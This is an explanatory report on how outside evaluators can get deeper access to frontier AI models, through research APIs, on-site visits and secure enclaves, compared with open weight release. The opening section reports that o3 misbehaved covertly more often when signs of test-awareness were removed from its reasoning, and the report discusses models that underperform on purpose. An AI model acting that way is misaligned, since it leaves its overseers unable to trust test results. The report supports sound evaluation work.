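Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to test whether suspecting an evaluation changes how often the model covertly misbehaves. When they removed passages in which o3 suspected it was being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. In a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent when they inserted such passages. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access can't run this experiment, because it requires changing the model's reasoning partway through.

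A model's written reasoning can also fail to show that it has recognised a test. Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that the model had recognised a test without writing so in 6.5 percent of cases. It wrote so in 0.8 percent. The higher figure depends on how well Anthropic's tools interpret those internal states, and outsiders can't check it without access to the states.

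Apollo Research therefore asks for access to at least raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning, the relevant tools and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer's own staff can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should also be able to. Apollo tests models for AI companies before release, so it would benefit from these rules. Its evidence is also mostly about models' behavioural tendencies rather than their capabilities. For a capability threshold, the corresponding worry is that a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms.

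### Why developers are cautious

Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version of a model to plan a cyberattack. An honest evaluator who works with several developers might unintentionally carry design knowledge from one to another. Preventing this takes staff time, and some developers may lack people with the right experience. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless consider leaks by evaluators unlikely.

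Theft of the weights would be worse. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses this as an example of accidental exposure. But Meta had distributed copies, so the leak is a reason to keep weights on the developer's servers and only a weak argument against deeper tests there.

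A report for RUSI, which drew on 39 experts, found that developers still decide on access case by case and that security expectations are inconsistent. Permission to change a model's internals carried the highest overall risk. Ordinary prompting carried a medium risk of theft, because someone can train an imitation on a model's answers. Stolen login details and accounts that stay active after an evaluation ends increased the risk at every level of access. The usual remedies are stronger login checks and accounts that expire automatically.

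Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They did not count breaches, so their work doesn't show how often evaluator access leads to one. Google supported the project. The rating for changing a model's internals also needs some interpretation, because an evaluator who retrains a separate copy can't alter the model that customers use. The main danger is that the retrained copy escapes.

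### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API", an interface that gives researchers more than an ordinary customer gets. An evaluation that included fine-tuning might work like this:

1. The developer loads a separate copy of the model and opens a temporary account for the evaluator.
2. The evaluator uploads training examples and chooses the training settings.
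3. The developer's servers retrain the copy.
4. The evaluator tests it and requests internal measurements, such as the activations in one layer while it answers a question.
5. The developer deletes the copy and closes the account.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) uses "de facto white-box" access to mean that an evaluator can run any analysis without copying the weights. It cites two existing projects, the National Deep Inference Fabric and NNsight, as evidence that suitable tools are emerging. Commercial fine-tuning services already provide some of this access, but they screen the training data and return no internal measurements.

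The evaluator sees the retrained model's answers and whatever measurements the interface allows. The developer can see the evaluator's questions and training data, which may reveal a private test. The developer could also reject dangerous examples or load a different model, and the evaluator would have trouble detecting a substitution.

Internal measurements can also reveal the weights. Many steps inside a model multiply a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W*:

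*y* = *Wx*

If the input *x* contains 10,000 numbers, 10,000 suitable pairs of *x* and the output *y* are enough to work out the weight matrix *W* exactly, at least when the interface reports them precisely. A developer therefore has to limit the measurements or return only summaries, such as whether the model appears to recognise a test. Setting one limit for everybody is difficult because researchers in different areas need very different access, as Bucknall and Trager found.

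The developer has to supply processors and staff, but this could let evaluators run tests they couldn't otherwise afford. A university group without the processors to retrain a model as large as Kimi K3 could do more with a good interface to a closed model than with a free download of an open one.

### Working on the developer's premises

A developer can also invite evaluators to work on site, using company machines from which they can't copy files. It screens them beforehand and gives them temporary accounts with only the permissions they need. It records what they open and may check their notes for secrets before they leave.

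Evaluators can learn the most by visiting the developer, because they can question staff and read internal reports as well as test the model. But the developer chooses what the visitors' accounts can access, and visitors can't ask for a document they don't know exists. The developer can also watch them prepare their tests. The main resource required is people's time, since a member of staff has to coordinate each visit and evaluators may be away for weeks.

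Anthropic gave METR employee-like access, which shows that a leading developer will accept something close to on-site evaluation. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell had called that format "preferred but currently unfeasible". They were thinking partly of inspections across borders, which governments might treat as espionage, and noted that AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They expected voluntary visits to be possible in the meantime.

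### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer. The computer's chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also holds a secret key from its manufacturer, which it uses to sign a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software running in the enclave. Outsiders can check the signature to confirm that the enclave is running the program they agreed to.

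Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used an enclave to keep Google's weights secret from evaluators and the evaluators' questions secret from Google. Their procedure works as follows:

1. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power.
2. Both sides check the signed fingerprint.
3. If they need to, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test so that each can write compatible code.
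4. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted. Code runs only after both sides approve it.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends out the overall results and shuts down.

Either side can black out trade secrets in its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

If the evaluator receives only overall scores, refusals and wrong answers may look the same. Before the test starts, the evaluator should therefore write code that counts them separately, since nobody can review the answers afterwards.

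The signature proves which weights the enclave ran, but the developer could have supplied a weaker version than the one it sells. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose that the enclave publish the test result with the model's fingerprint, and that the developer later serve customers from an enclave too. Customers could then check that they are using the model that the evaluator tested. This would resolve a common doubt about whether a tested pre-release checkpoint is the same model that customers receive. It would not reveal a hidden ability, because a model trained to underperform still has a valid fingerprint.

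Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. In Google's trial, the model's owner also ran the cloud service. The design is meant to withstand an untrustworthy host unless the host colludes with the manufacturer, but a neutral host would have reassured the evaluators more.

### What the enclave trials have shown

Three published trials give some idea of what enclaves cost and how far the work has got.

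| Trial | Model | Test | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined pilot, 2024 | GPT-2, at most 1.5 billion parameters | Five rows of biology data | 28 minutes, including approval |
| Attestable Audits prototype, 2025 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | Three benchmarks, 500 prompts each | About 48 times the cost on an ordinary graphics processor |
| Google trial, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size not public | Private sets of safety prompts | Less than 5 percent extra computing, a figure from a 2023 paper |

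*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial, in which the nonprofit OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and AISI. GPT-2 stood in for a confidential model. The process took 28 minutes, but transferring the data, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. The rest was spent preparing and approving the computation, even with everyone on the same call. The pilot also left the model's architecture visible to the researcher, which a frontier developer would be unlikely to accept.

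The second trial was slow because it used ordinary processors instead of graphics processors. At the reported speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues put the extra cost at 21.7 times, but that figure compares the two kinds of processor without an enclave. Their prices per 100,000 tokens, $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor, give a ratio of about 48. The more compressed model scored 51.4 percent on the MMLU exam and the less compressed one scored 58.9 percent, so an evaluator who had to compress a model to fit it into an enclave might miss an ability.

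Google's trial went further because both sides had real secrets to protect. AVERI and the benchmark organisation MLCommons were the evaluators, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test. Trask and colleagues call it the first trial of its kind, but some of them work for Google, and the model tested, Flash Lite, is a lightweight one.

Speed is becoming less of an obstacle to running models under confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that software and configuration changes can make newer chips almost as fast in protected use as in ordinary use. Training may be harder. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns of substantial overheads, particularly when training involves a lot of data.

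None of the three trials retrained a model or studied its internal states. The evaluators got strong protection for their questions and a certificate of what ran, but their tests were no deeper than ordinary prompting. Enclaves could in principle host fine-tuning too, but these trials don't show that it works for a frontier model.

The US government also plans to study confidential testing. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement in March to develop ways of testing models while keeping the model, data or questions confidential. The announcement named no model or trial, so it isn't evidence that the technique has been used on frontier models.

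### Private access compared with open release

Private access could match or beat open release on three of the four points in the table, provided the developer grants enough of it.

| | Private weight-level access | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Can include retraining, internal states, helpful-only versions and internal reports, if the developer agrees | Retraining and internal states for anyone, but no internal information |
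| Timing | Can start before launch, while the developer can still change its plans | Usually starts after release |
| Independent testers | Those whom the developer or a government selects | Anyone with the skill and hardware |
| Reversibility | The developer can close accounts and delete retrained copies | Nobody can recall the copies |

The clearest advantage of private access is that evaluators can test a model before its release. CIO Dive reported that CAISI had reached agreements to do this with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such agreements don't guarantee access to the weights, but weight-level tests could be done in the same period. If an evaluator found that a little retraining took a model over a capability threshold, the developer could delay the launch or protect the weights better.

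Private access, like public release, can't be fully reversed. Evaluators still know what they learned about a model's design after their accounts are closed, and a stolen copy of the weights is as hard to recall as a published one. But the developer takes these risks with a few people it can screen, instead of making the weights available to everyone.

Open release lets many more people look for mistakes. Suppose each team has an independent 30 percent chance of bringing out a hidden ability. The chance that at least one team succeeds is about 66 percent with three teams (1 − 0.7³) and over 99.9 percent with 20. Real teams often use similar methods, so the gain would be smaller. The gain also depends on people doing the work, which few have done so far.

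### What openness still adds

Even under a generous access scheme, someone still decides who may test the model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that a narrow group is increasingly making decisions about access on national security grounds and on terms that others can't see. Whoever controls access may never invite an academic with an unusual idea, and may stop inviting an evaluator who publishes an embarrassing result. If the weights were public, nobody could stop either of them from testing a copy they had already downloaded.

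Open weights also let evaluators keep their questions secret without an enclave, and let others repeat the test later.

A developer could offer some of this privately by preserving old versions for later tests, letting an independent body choose the evaluators, and giving up its right to block their findings. A law could require these terms. They would make private tests much more credible, but outsiders would still depend on the developer to honour them or on a government to enforce them.

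Anyone can keep a copy of openly released weights, so evaluators don't need that assurance, but nobody can undo the release either. A developer that plans to publish its weights can still let evaluators test them privately first and publish only if the evaluators find no dangerous capability.
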